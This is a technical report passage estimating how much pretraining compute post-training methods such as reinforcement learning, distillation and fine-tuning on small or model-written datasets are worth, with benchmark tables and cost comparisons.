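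These estimates are uncertain because the curve for scores before reinforcement learning fits only moderately well. Moving the curve's floor within its margin of error changes the gain of 36 to anything from about 25 to 55. Reinforcement learning also used 10²⁰ FLOP, more than the pretraining of any of the models. Counting that compute would reduce a gain of 36 to about 14 for the model with the most pretraining compute, and to about 2 for one with a tenth as much. The figures shouldn't be applied to language models, because chess has an exact check for every move and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens.

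### Learning to reason from another model's examples

A smaller model can also learn to produce long chains of thought by distillation, without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) isolated the value of reasoning in *Scale or Reason?*, first titled *When Does Reasoning Matter?*. They had one teacher model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, answer the same 1.3 million general prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other.

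On open-ended mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning scored 55.4%, while the 14-billion-parameter model trained on plain answers scored 53.6%. If all the Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on the same amount of text, training on reasoning was worth more than a 4.7-fold increase in training compute. The following estimates come from matching the other scores to the curve for plain answers, with straight lines between neighboring model sizes.

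| Model size | Mathematics, open-ended | Mathematics, multiple choice | General, open-ended | General, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | 5.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 billion | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 14 billion | 5.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.8 |

The bottom two rows, and the 5.4 in the row above them, are less reliable because they extrapolate the curve beyond the largest model. Most of the estimates lie between 1 and 6, below Epoch AI's central value of 10. The baseline here is stronger because the comparison models also learned from the same large teacher. The teacher's training compute therefore can't explain the difference between the two sets of models, although a developer without such a teacher couldn't repeat the result.

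Boizard and colleagues draw a less favorable conclusion about reasoning because they compare models at equal compute. Reasoning examples are 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers, so they take more compute to train on and to generate. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on plain answers used a fifth of the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning and matched its performance. Reasoning was competitive mainly on open-ended tasks, at 7 billion parameters and above. The training compute in this comparison evidently covers only fine-tuning, since pretraining the larger model would have taken more than twice as much compute as pretraining the smaller one. The comparison is therefore useful for choosing between existing models, but the gains in the table are more informative for a developer who also has to pretrain the model.

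In the same study, limiting reasoning examples to the last 25% of the training data took less compute and preserved most of the improvement on open-ended mathematics.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A gain of 10 could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second explanation. They measured the share of problems that open models solved at least once in a given number of attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt, the trained models were clearly better. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter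 base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems on which fewer than 5% of its attempts were correct, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also found that the base model already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding its existing solutions but loses some rarer ones. Distillation did extend coverage, since a teacher can supply reasoning that the student would not have produced.

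Other teams have reproduced the crossover. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-14B, costing about three dollars, in which reinforcement learning raised the one-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered coverage with 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls the result decisive, which seems too strong. The two coverage values match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the whole drop may come from a single problem.

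If Yue and colleagues are right, the compute-equivalent gain depends on the number of attempts. It is well above 1 for a user who asks once, and below 1 for a system that can generate hundreds of answers and recognize a correct one. Most users ask once, and as the results on answer selection showed, recognizing the correct answer is often the hard part. So even pure sharpening can be worth a lot of pretraining.

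A model may learn to solve new problems even as its coverage falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it could solve were no longer solved. Total coverage doesn't show these gains and losses separately. The losses came from continuing to train on problems that the model already solved fairly often. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

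The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) finds that gains in mathematics mostly draw on what the base model could already do, but that reinforcement learning extended coverage on a type of logic puzzle that is probably rarer in pretraining data. It also cautions that coverage is sensitive to the sampling settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in stages on a family of synthetic programming puzzles. The model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each before training, and all of them afterwards.

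The chess study examined this more directly by recording the probability of every legal move. If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model's preferences, it would strengthen the model's favorite moves by the same rule in every position, but the best-fitting rule of that kind accounted for only about 17% of the overall change. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. That mixture would explain why one-attempt scores rose substantially while coverage with 16 attempts hardly changed in the larger models.

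Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues point out that even random text would contain a correct solution given enough attempts, so the claim that a base model can already solve a problem means something only for a stated number of attempts. On the programming puzzles, the base model had no success in 12,800 attempts, which implies an average success rate of probably less than about 0.02%. Going from that rate to solving every puzzle is a new ability for any practical purpose. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current methods mostly preserve the base model's coverage, and notes that reinforcement learning seems unlikely to produce advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities on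 tasks well within the limit of what the base model can do and may add new behavior on tasks near that limit.

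## Fine-tuning on specialist, small or model-written datasets

A developer can fine-tune a model on any text that resembles the desired output, whereas reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers. The text can be billions of tokens from a specialist field, a few hundred or a few thousand excellent examples, or examples written by a model. In the 2023 survey, the estimated gains from such fine-tuning are equivalent to multiplying training compute by between about 5 and more than 67. The gains vary mostly because some base models had seen little of the relevant material, and partly because some examples came from a stronger model that another developer had spent compute to train.

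### Minerva

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, trained Google's three PaLM models further on mathematical text and called the results Minerva. They assembled 58 GB of scientific papers and 60 GB of web pages, 38.5 billion tokens in total, none of which had been in PaLM's pretraining data. Programs that clean web pages for training often delete the code that represents formulas, so the team wrote a procedure that kept it. As in pretraining, the models were trained to predict the next token.

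The table shows scores before and after this training, with the compute-equivalent gain in brackets. For the two harder tests, the gain is a lower bound from pair comparison. For the other two, it comes from a straight line between neighboring PaLM models. In the last row, that line is extended beyond the largest PaLM model.

| PaLM size | MATH (competition problems) | OCWCourses (undergraduate science) | GSM8K (word problems) | MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams) |
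|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 → 14.1 (>63) | 1.5 → 7.7 (>63) | 4.1 → 16.2 (2.3) | 22.0 → 35.6 (4.8) |
| 62 billion | 4.4 → 27.6 (>8.6) | 5.9 → 12.9 (>8.6) | 33.0 → 52.4 (5.9) | 39.1 → 53.9 (5.1) |
| 540 billion | 8.8 → 33.6 (no larger model) | 7.1 → 17.6 (no larger model) | 56.5 → 58.8 (1.2) | 58.7 → 63.9 (1.8) |

The survey gives 67 where the table has 63 because the survey divides the rounded sizes, 540 billion by 8 billion. Its figure of about 5 for GSM8K and MMLU-STEM matches the middle row of the table.

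The bound for OCWCourses is fragile because the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM by only 0.6 points, or fewer than two of the 272 problems. The bound for MATH is firmer, but it depends on PaLM's poor performance. A 63-fold increase in size raised PaLM's score by only 7.3 points, while OpenAI's davinci-002, a general-purpose model, scored 19.1%. PaLM probably improved so little because its training text contained few intact formulas, which are common in MATH problems. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated PaLM's trend and estimated 1,700 for MATH, or 1,200,000 with majority voting added, but they considered some of these estimates implausibly high. GSM8K problems are mostly plain English, so PaLM improved quickly on them with scale and the same corpus was worth far less.

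The gains in the bottom row may be small simply because Google trained the largest model on fewer tokens of the new mixture, rather than because of its size. The largest model was trained on 26 billion tokens, the middle one on 109 billion and the smallest on 164 billion, or about 3%, 14% and 21% of the 780 billion tokens used to pretrain PaLM. The survey's figure of 10% of pretraining is based on chip time for the largest model, but the gain of 67 belongs to the smallest, which used about twice that share.

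Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH's own training problems, which raised its score from 1.5% to 5.6%. That beats the untuned 62-billion-parameter model, so the fine-tuning was worth more than a 7-fold increase in training compute. The same fine-tuning didn't help the 8-billion-parameter Minerva, which had already been fine-tuned. Its score went from 14.1% to 13.4% at best.

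Developers now include mathematical text in pretraining. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, put the amount used for Llama 3 at 3.7 trillion tokens, about 96 times the size of Minerva's corpus. Adding Minerva's corpus to such a model would presumably achieve little, so the factor of 67 reflects a gap in PaLM's training data that newer models don't have.

### Effective data transferred

The Minerva results show how much pretraining a specialist corpus can replace. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the reverse: how much specialist data pretraining can replace. They trained some models on Python code from scratch. They pretrained others on English text and then fine-tuned them on Python. The effective data transferred is the additional Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to match a pretrained model of the same size.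 When fine-tuning data is scarce, it follows a simple formula:

effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (parameters)^β

Data is measured in characters. For pretraining on English text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or 470 times the Python used for fine-tuning. In Hernandez and colleagues' chart, the factor for this case is about 1,000, so the formula is only a rough guide to individual cases.

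The exponents imply that ten times the fine-tuning data multiplies the effective data by 1.5, while ten times the parameters multiplies it by 2.4. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that making the model 10 times larger helps about as much as collecting 100 times more fine-tuning data. A model 10 times larger takes 10 times the compute to pretrain on the same amount of text, so a hundredfold increase in specialist data would have a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. This estimate is approximate and comes from small models and a single pair of domains, but it suggests that the gain rises slowly with the amount of specialist data.

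Pretraining on material closer to the task makes additional fine-tuning examples less useful. When code in other programming languages made up half of the pretraining text, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, so ten times the fine-tuning data increased the effective data by only about 25%. The same pattern would explain why Minerva gained nothing from fine-tuning on the MATH training problems.

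Pretraining can also hurt performance when Python data is plentiful. The smallest pretrained models ended up worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, and more fine-tuning data didn't close the gap. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification". They didn't investigate whether better training settings would prevent it, and they note that large models might behave differently.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) varies the number of pretraining steps instead of the model's size, and predicts the test loss directly. This design is closer to what is needed to estimate a compute-equivalent gain, because doubling the steps doubles the compute when the model's size is fixed.

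### Small sets of examples written by people

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts paired with responses, about 750,000 tokens. They chose most of these examples from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and a writing forum, and wrote another 200 responses themselves in the style of a helpful assistant. Human raters compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts and judged its response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 examples.

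These results can't be used to estimate a compute-equivalent gain, because every competing system had its own post-training. An estimate would need ratings of larger LLaMA models without post-training. The comparison with Alpaca does show that 1,000 well-chosen examples can replace 52,000, but this mainly reduces the data needed, since fine-tuning takes little compute with either dataset. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, Zhou and colleagues found that more varied prompts and better responses improved the results, while adding more examples of the same kind might not.

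*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports StarCoder's average scores over six programming languages before and after fine-tuning on a small programming dataset. StarCoder has 16 billion parameters, and the dataset contained 5,000 Git commits and about 8,600 chat dialogues. A Git commit is a saved change to a program with a short message describing it. The message, such as "Verify the input length", serves as the instruction, and the changed code is the response. The team avoided data written by OpenAI's models.

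| Task | StarCoder | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program from a description | 27.6% | 35.5% |
| Fixing a bug | 13.4% | 27.0% |
| Explaining a program | 0.0% | 24.5% |

StarCoder scored zero on explanations because it wrote more code instead of prose. The ratio for that task is not useful, since more pretraining on code might never have changed this. Every dataset the team tried improved program writing by a similar amount, but only the commits, about a fifth of which fix bugs, greatly improved bug fixing.

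Lifland and colleagues estimated that OctoPack's gain on HumanEval was worth about 4 to 80 times as much training compute, depending on the model, and settled on about 10 times for an average task. The upper end looks much too high. On the Python problems, fine-tuning raised StarCoder's score from 33.6% to 46.2% and the 6-billion-parameter CodeGeeX2's from 35.9% to 44.7%. Based on the slope of Lifland and colleagues' own HumanEval curve, these improvements are worth only about 2.9 and 2.1 times as much training compute.

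The fine-tuned CodeGeeX2 beats the untuned StarCoder, which is more than twice its size. This comparison doesn't help estimate the value of fine-tuning, because CodeGeeX2 also beats StarCoder without it.

### A thousand reasoning examples

In early 2025, two teams showed that very small datasets could also teach a model to write long chains of thought. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model.

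Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 difficult questions and had a Gemini reasoning model write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They removed the questions that Qwen2.5 models could already answer, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring long chains of thought. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team then made the model reason for longer by blocking the end marker and adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This raised the score to 56.7%, which is two more problems.

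An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions to be correct. The dataset therefore probably taught the model to try an approach, check the result and start again if necessary, rather than teaching it much mathematics. The tuned model scored higher than majority voting among up to 64 answers from the untuned model. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain, while training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave much worse results.

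Ye and colleagues raised the AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1% by fine-tuning on only 817 examples. The dataset is small because they selected heavily from tens of millions of problems, using several models to discard those that were too easy. They then chose among solutions written by people and by models such as DeepSeek-R1. The dataset's size doesn't reflect the compute used for this selection.

The two teams report scores 10 points apart for the same untuned model, probably because they sampled its answers differently. Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 random attempts per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one attempt, choosing the most likely token at each step. This gap alone would greatly change an estimate of compute-equivalent gain. If ten times the training compute tripled the odds of a correct answer, LIMO's improvement to 57.1% would be worth about 54 times the training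 compute measured from the lower baseline, and about 15 times measured from the higher one.

Neither figure is a real estimate, because the slope is invented. Measuring the slope would require scores from larger Qwen2.5 models without reasoning training, but each team tested only one size of untuned model.

Much of the performance clearly came from the base model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer Qwen2.5 model, but its pretraining data was poorer, especially in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. A gain measured on Qwen2.5 is therefore weak evidence of what the same examples would do for another model, even one of equal size.

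### Larger datasets that lower scores

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two much larger public datasets. NuminaMath pairs problems with ordinary step-by-step solutions, and OpenThoughts contains long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | No further tuning | NuminaMath (100,000 examples) | OpenThoughts (114,000) | LIMO (817) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 6.5 | 50.2 | 57.1 |
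| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 59.2 | 80.6 | 94.8 |
| Chinese college entrance exam | 72.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 | 81.0 |
| Elementary mathematics in Chinese | 56.7 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 76.2 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 48.0 | 25.8 | 42.9 | 66.7 |
| Average of ten tests | 49.9 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 72.8 |

Fine-tuning on NuminaMath lowered the score on all ten tests, so its compute-equivalent gain is below 1 even in mathematics. The starting model had already been through extensive post-training, and the new examples may have replaced good ways of answering with worse ones. Fine-tuning on OpenThoughts more than tripled the AIME score but lowered the scores on elementary mathematics and science questions, which a survey based on AIME alone would have missed.

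Ye and colleagues attribute LIMO's lead to careful selection. In their tests, replacing easy problems with hard ones added 16 points on AIME, and the best-written solutions produced scores about 15 points higher than the worst. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) casts doubt on this explanation. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on LIMO and on a dataset that it labels as low quality. The low-quality data gave a higher average over four tests, 68.8% against 61.6%, including 50.0% against 40.0% on the 2025 AIME. LIMO still improved the AIME 2024 score, to 61.0%, but its GPQA score of 53.5% was about 13 points below the one Ye and colleagues report.

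### Puzzles that a model writes for itself

A model can also write its own training data if something filters out the mistakes. *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) does this with programming puzzles, each of which is a short Python function that returns "true" only for a correct answer. In one puzzle, the correct answer is the number that gives 174,653 when added to 50,000. Running the function shows whether an answer is right, so nobody has to write tests or grade solutions.

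The procedure has four steps:

1. Show the model some existing puzzles and have it write new ones. Discard any that don't run or that have trivial answers.
2. Have the model attempt each new puzzle 128 times.
3. Run every attempt and keep up to eight correct solutions per puzzle.
4. Fine-tune the model on the puzzles and their correct solutions.

The team used three GPT-Neo models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and collected a million puzzle-solution pairs from each. It tested the fine-tuned models on 228 puzzles written by people.

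Davidson and colleagues estimate from the smallest model's results that fine-tuning was worth more than a 22-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning raised that model's score by more than switching to the largest model did, and the largest model took about 22 times as much compute to pretrain. The scores are the share of puzzles solved at least once in 100 attempts, which is a fair measure here because each answer can be checked against the puzzle itself.

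The estimate's weak point is its baseline, a model given five solved puzzles in its prompt but not fine-tuned on code. The new puzzles also imitated training puzzles from the same collection as the test. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger baseline would reduce the gain. Lifland and colleagues lowered the estimated gain to about 5 for an average task, partly because most tasks can't be checked automatically.

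The survey's one-time compute figure of 0.04% covers only the fine-tuning. A million pairs, with at most eight solutions kept per puzzle, require at least 125,000 puzzles and therefore at least 16 million attempts. Generating the data may well have taken more compute than training on it, although both are small compared with pretraining.

The experiment also shows unusually clearly how much the source of the data matters. The table shows the 2.7-billion-parameter model's score after fine-tuning on data from different sources, including Codex, a much stronger model.

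| Source of the training data | Puzzles solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Puzzles by people, 635 solutions by Codex | 10.5% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 15.4% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 18.9% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion (the model itself) | 20.6% |
| Codex, solutions not checked | 21.5% |
| Codex, solutions checked | 38.2% |

Data from the smallest model doubled the score of a model 22 times its size. This is possible because the Python interpreter discards the small model's many wrong solutions, leaving data far more accurate than the model's unfiltered output. Checking also made the data that models wrote for themselves nearly as useful as unchecked data from Codex. But when both sets of solutions were checked, the Codex data was much more useful, which suggests that its puzzles were also more instructive.

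### Learning from a stronger model

When model-written data isn't checked automatically, its quality depends on the model that wrote it. The survey's example is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned in 2023 on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT took about 10 times as much compute to train.

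That ratio depends on a guess about the training compute of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Davidson and colleagues assumed that it was more than GPT-3's and less than a tenth of GPT-4's, which gives a range of 4 to 24 times Orca's compute, and they took the geometric midpoint. ChatGPT had also been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. An unenhanced model with the same pretraining would have been easier to match, so the gain over unenhanced models might be larger.

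A more basic problem is that the compute-equivalent gain counts only the student's own pretraining and leaves out the compute used to train its teachers. By the survey's estimates, GPT-4 took about 240 times as much training compute as Orca, and some of what OpenAI's models learned with that compute reached Orca through their explanations. Adding all of GPT-4's compute to Orca's would reduce the gain from 10 to about 0.04. That figure would understate the gain, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 for other purposes and one teacher can be used to train any number of students.

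The relevant figure depends on the developer. A small company with access to a stronger model's outputs can avoid a great deal of pretraining. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so this technique can't improve the largest models, as Davidson and colleagues point out. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply a frontier model's compute by 10 for "learning from a teacher", and Lifland and colleagues accordingly left Orca's gain out of their running total.

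A model trained to imitate a stronger one may improve only on tasks that its training data covers, which could make it less general than the stronger model. Davidson and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gudibande and colleagues that suggests this, but they thought Orca seemed remarkably general and were unsure how much the problem mattered. *OctoPack* cites the same work for a different risk, that training on a stronger model's outputs can reinforce the weaker model's tendency to make things up.

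Since 2025, the most prominent use of this method has been to train student models on long chains of thought from teacher models. Muennighoff and colleagues list several 32-billion-parameter students, along with their teachers' scores. The first row is the untuned model they used for s1.

| Student | Examples | Teacher and its AIME score | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
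| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without added thinking time | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 60.0 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 50.0 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1, 79.8 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1-distill | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1, 79.8 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

On AIME, every student model scored below its teacher, and the students of the strongest teacher did best. With 17,000 training examples each, DeepSeek-R1's student scored 20 points higher than QwQ's. The teacher seems to matter even when the questions stay the same. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the successor to s1 replaced the Gemini chains of thought with ones from DeepSeek-R1, and Muennighoff and colleagues describe the new model as better.

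Training on more data from the same teacher model also helps, but the gains are small relative to the added data. The student model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3 points higher on AIME (about three problems) and 1.3 points higher on MATH-500 than the one trained on 17,000.

Converting these scores into pretraining compute would again require larger untuned models from the same family. Boizard and colleagues' estimates of 1 to 6 are more informative, but they measure only the value of the reasoning in the examples, not anything a student gains from having a strong teacher.

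## What the enhancements cost compared with pretraining

A compute-equivalent gain leaves out the one-time compute used to add an enhancement and the extra compute used for each answer. Published cost estimates usually also omit hiring people to write and label data, building tasks for reinforcement learning, and running failed experiments. In the 2023 survey, the one-time compute was mostly too small to affect the gains, but for the largest recent reinforcement learning runs, it can change them substantially.

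### One-time compute in the 2023 survey

If a developer fine-tunes a model on the hardware used to pretrain it, with the same operations per token, the number of parameters cancels out and the one-time share is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. For the verifier that picks the best of 100 answers to a math problem, Davidson and colleagues multiplied 7,500 problems by 100 solutions and about 200 tokens per solution to get 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of GPT-3's 300 billion. The model also had to generate those solutions, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training. Including this raises the share to about 0.07%.

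| Enhancement | Basis of the estimate | One-time share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level verifier | 800,000 steps × 50 tokens × 2 passes = 80 million tokens | ~0.001% |
| WebGPT | 6,209 demonstrations × 800 tokens × 2 to 5 passes = 10–25 million tokens | ~0.01% |
| Self-written puzzles | 100 million tokens | ~0.04% |
| Verifier | 150 million tokens | ~0.05% |
| Toolformer | 2,000 updates × 128 passages × 1,024 tokens = 262 million tokens | ~0.1% |
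| InstructGPT | 426 million tokens of demonstrations, 524 million of reinforcement learning | ~0.3% |
| AlphaCode | 3 GB of contest problems, against 715 GB of pretraining code | ~0.45% |
| Orca | 6 million examples × 1,000 tokens × 4 passes = 24 billion tokens | ~2.5% |
| RETRO | 3% of the pretraining text, with a model up to 10% larger | <3.3% |
| Minerva | 710,000 chip-hours, against 7.4 million | ~10% |

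Many of the token counts are guesses, but even a threefold error would leave most of the shares below 1%. A bigger problem is that the table omits the compute used to make the training data. Toolformer used a model to propose and test tool calls in more than a million documents, and OpenAI's models wrote all of Orca's explanations.

Training on the same datasets would take even less compute, relative to pretraining, for a newer model. Qwen3-4B's developers pretrained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the verifier's 150 million tokens would be about 0.0004% of the total.

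The lowest entry, 0.001%, relies on an assumption. OpenAI hasn't published how much text it used to train GPT-4, so Davidson and colleagues assumed 10 trillion tokens. The entry also comes from a different experiment than the gain of about 8. It covers the compute for training a large verifier on human labels, but the gain comes from small models that learned from the large verifier's labels.

Those human labels cost far more than the computing. At five seconds each, 800,000 labels take about 1,100 hours, and checking a step of competition mathematics must often take longer. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 1,100 hours would cost $22,000. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, and 0.001% of that is $500, so the labels would have cost 44 times as much as the computing.

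### Compute per answer

The survey's estimates of inference compute range from no increase to 200 times the original. The estimate for chain of thought, 10 times, comes from comparing the length of the worked steps in the prompts with the length of the bare answers. Tree of Thoughts, for which the survey doesn't estimate a gain, takes more than 100 times the compute of a single chain of thought, because it visits about 70 partial solutions to a puzzle and calls the model up to four times for each.

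WebGPT's multiple of 1 is misleading because it only applies when every model uses the browser, as in the comparison behind WebGPT's gain of about 13. WebGPT uses much more compute than a GPT-3 that answers immediately, because it has to read web pages and write a series of commands before it answers.

Inference cost hardly matters to someone who wants to show once that a model can do a task. For a widely used product it can outweigh the savings in training. The number of questions at which this happens is

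break-even = training compute saved / extra compute per question

The verifier is a good example, because a GPT-3 model with about 6.7 billion parameters and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. Suppose that each answer is 200 tokens long and that reading a token takes as much compute as writing one:

- The large model uses 2 × 175 billion × 200 = 7 × 10¹³ FLOP for its one answer.
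- The small system writes 100 answers and scores 100, which takes 200 × 2 × 6.7 billion × 200 ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about 8 times as much.
- The extra compute per question is therefore about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
- Pretraining the small model instead of the large one saves about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Dividing the saving by the extra compute per question gives a break-even point of about 650 million questions. A service that answers a million questions a day would reach that number in less than two years. With 13 candidates instead of 100, the two systems would use about the same compute per question. With fewer than 13, the small system would use less total compute no matter how many questions it answered, though it would probably be less accurate.

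The break-even point also depends on the number of pretraining tokens and the length of the answers. With 36 trillion pretraining tokens instead of 300 billion, the saving would be 120 times larger and the break-even point would be about 78 billion questions. But reasoning models write much longer answers, and at 10,000 tokens per answer the break-even point would fall to about 1.6 billion questions.

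All these numbers are based on the assumption that users only ask questions on which the two systems perform equally well. A larger model would also be better at many other tasks. But a developer pays for pretraining at the start, while the price of answering tends to fall. In Epoch AI's example, a task costs $50,000 when a model can first do it. If costs fell tenfold a year, the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, it would cost $500 two years later. The break-even point would therefore come later in money than in compute.

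### How much compute now goes to reinforcement learning

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains. Epoch AI quotes him in a 2025 analysis of how far such training could grow. OpenAI had already used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, a figure that most likely covers only reasoning training. Epoch AI reasoned that if that growth continued, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year, and would then have to grow more slowly.

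DeepSeek published figures for its own models in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives outside estimates for Google and Qwen. The share for Olmo 3.1 is calculated from the GPU counts in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The share for the coding model Composer 2.5 comes secondhand from *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* (Creeta).

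| Model | What the figure covers | Share of pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | All post-training | 0.2% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Reinforcement learning | ~20% | Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | Reinforcement learning | <1% | Epoch AI |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Reinforcement learning | <0.01% | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | All post-training, at launch | probably <5% | Kourabi and Patel |
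| Qwen (as of January 2026) | All post-training | ~5% | Kourabi and Patel |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | All post-training | >10% | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (2025) | The final 21 days of reinforcement learning only | ~11% | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | All training after the open base model | ~570% | Creeta |

The three smallest shares belong to models trained partly on another model's reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 used reasoning from the R1 series, Llama-Nemotron from DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Their shares exclude the compute used to train those other models. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost $1 million, with the model generating about 2 trillion tokens.

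DeepSeek-V3.2's share is large partly because its developers trained more than one model. They first trained specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, each from the same base and with large-scale reinforcement learning. They then used these models to generate training data for the final model, which went through thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning.

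Composer 2.5 is the extreme case, and its figure is the least certain. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built it from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Creeta reports that a launch graphic attributed about 85% of the total compute to Cursor's own training. If the other 15% was Kimi K2.5's pretraining, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot used for that pretraining. Cursor's training may not all have been reinforcement learning. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the previous version from the same base model, first by continuing pretraining on mostly code and then by large-scale reinforcement learning.

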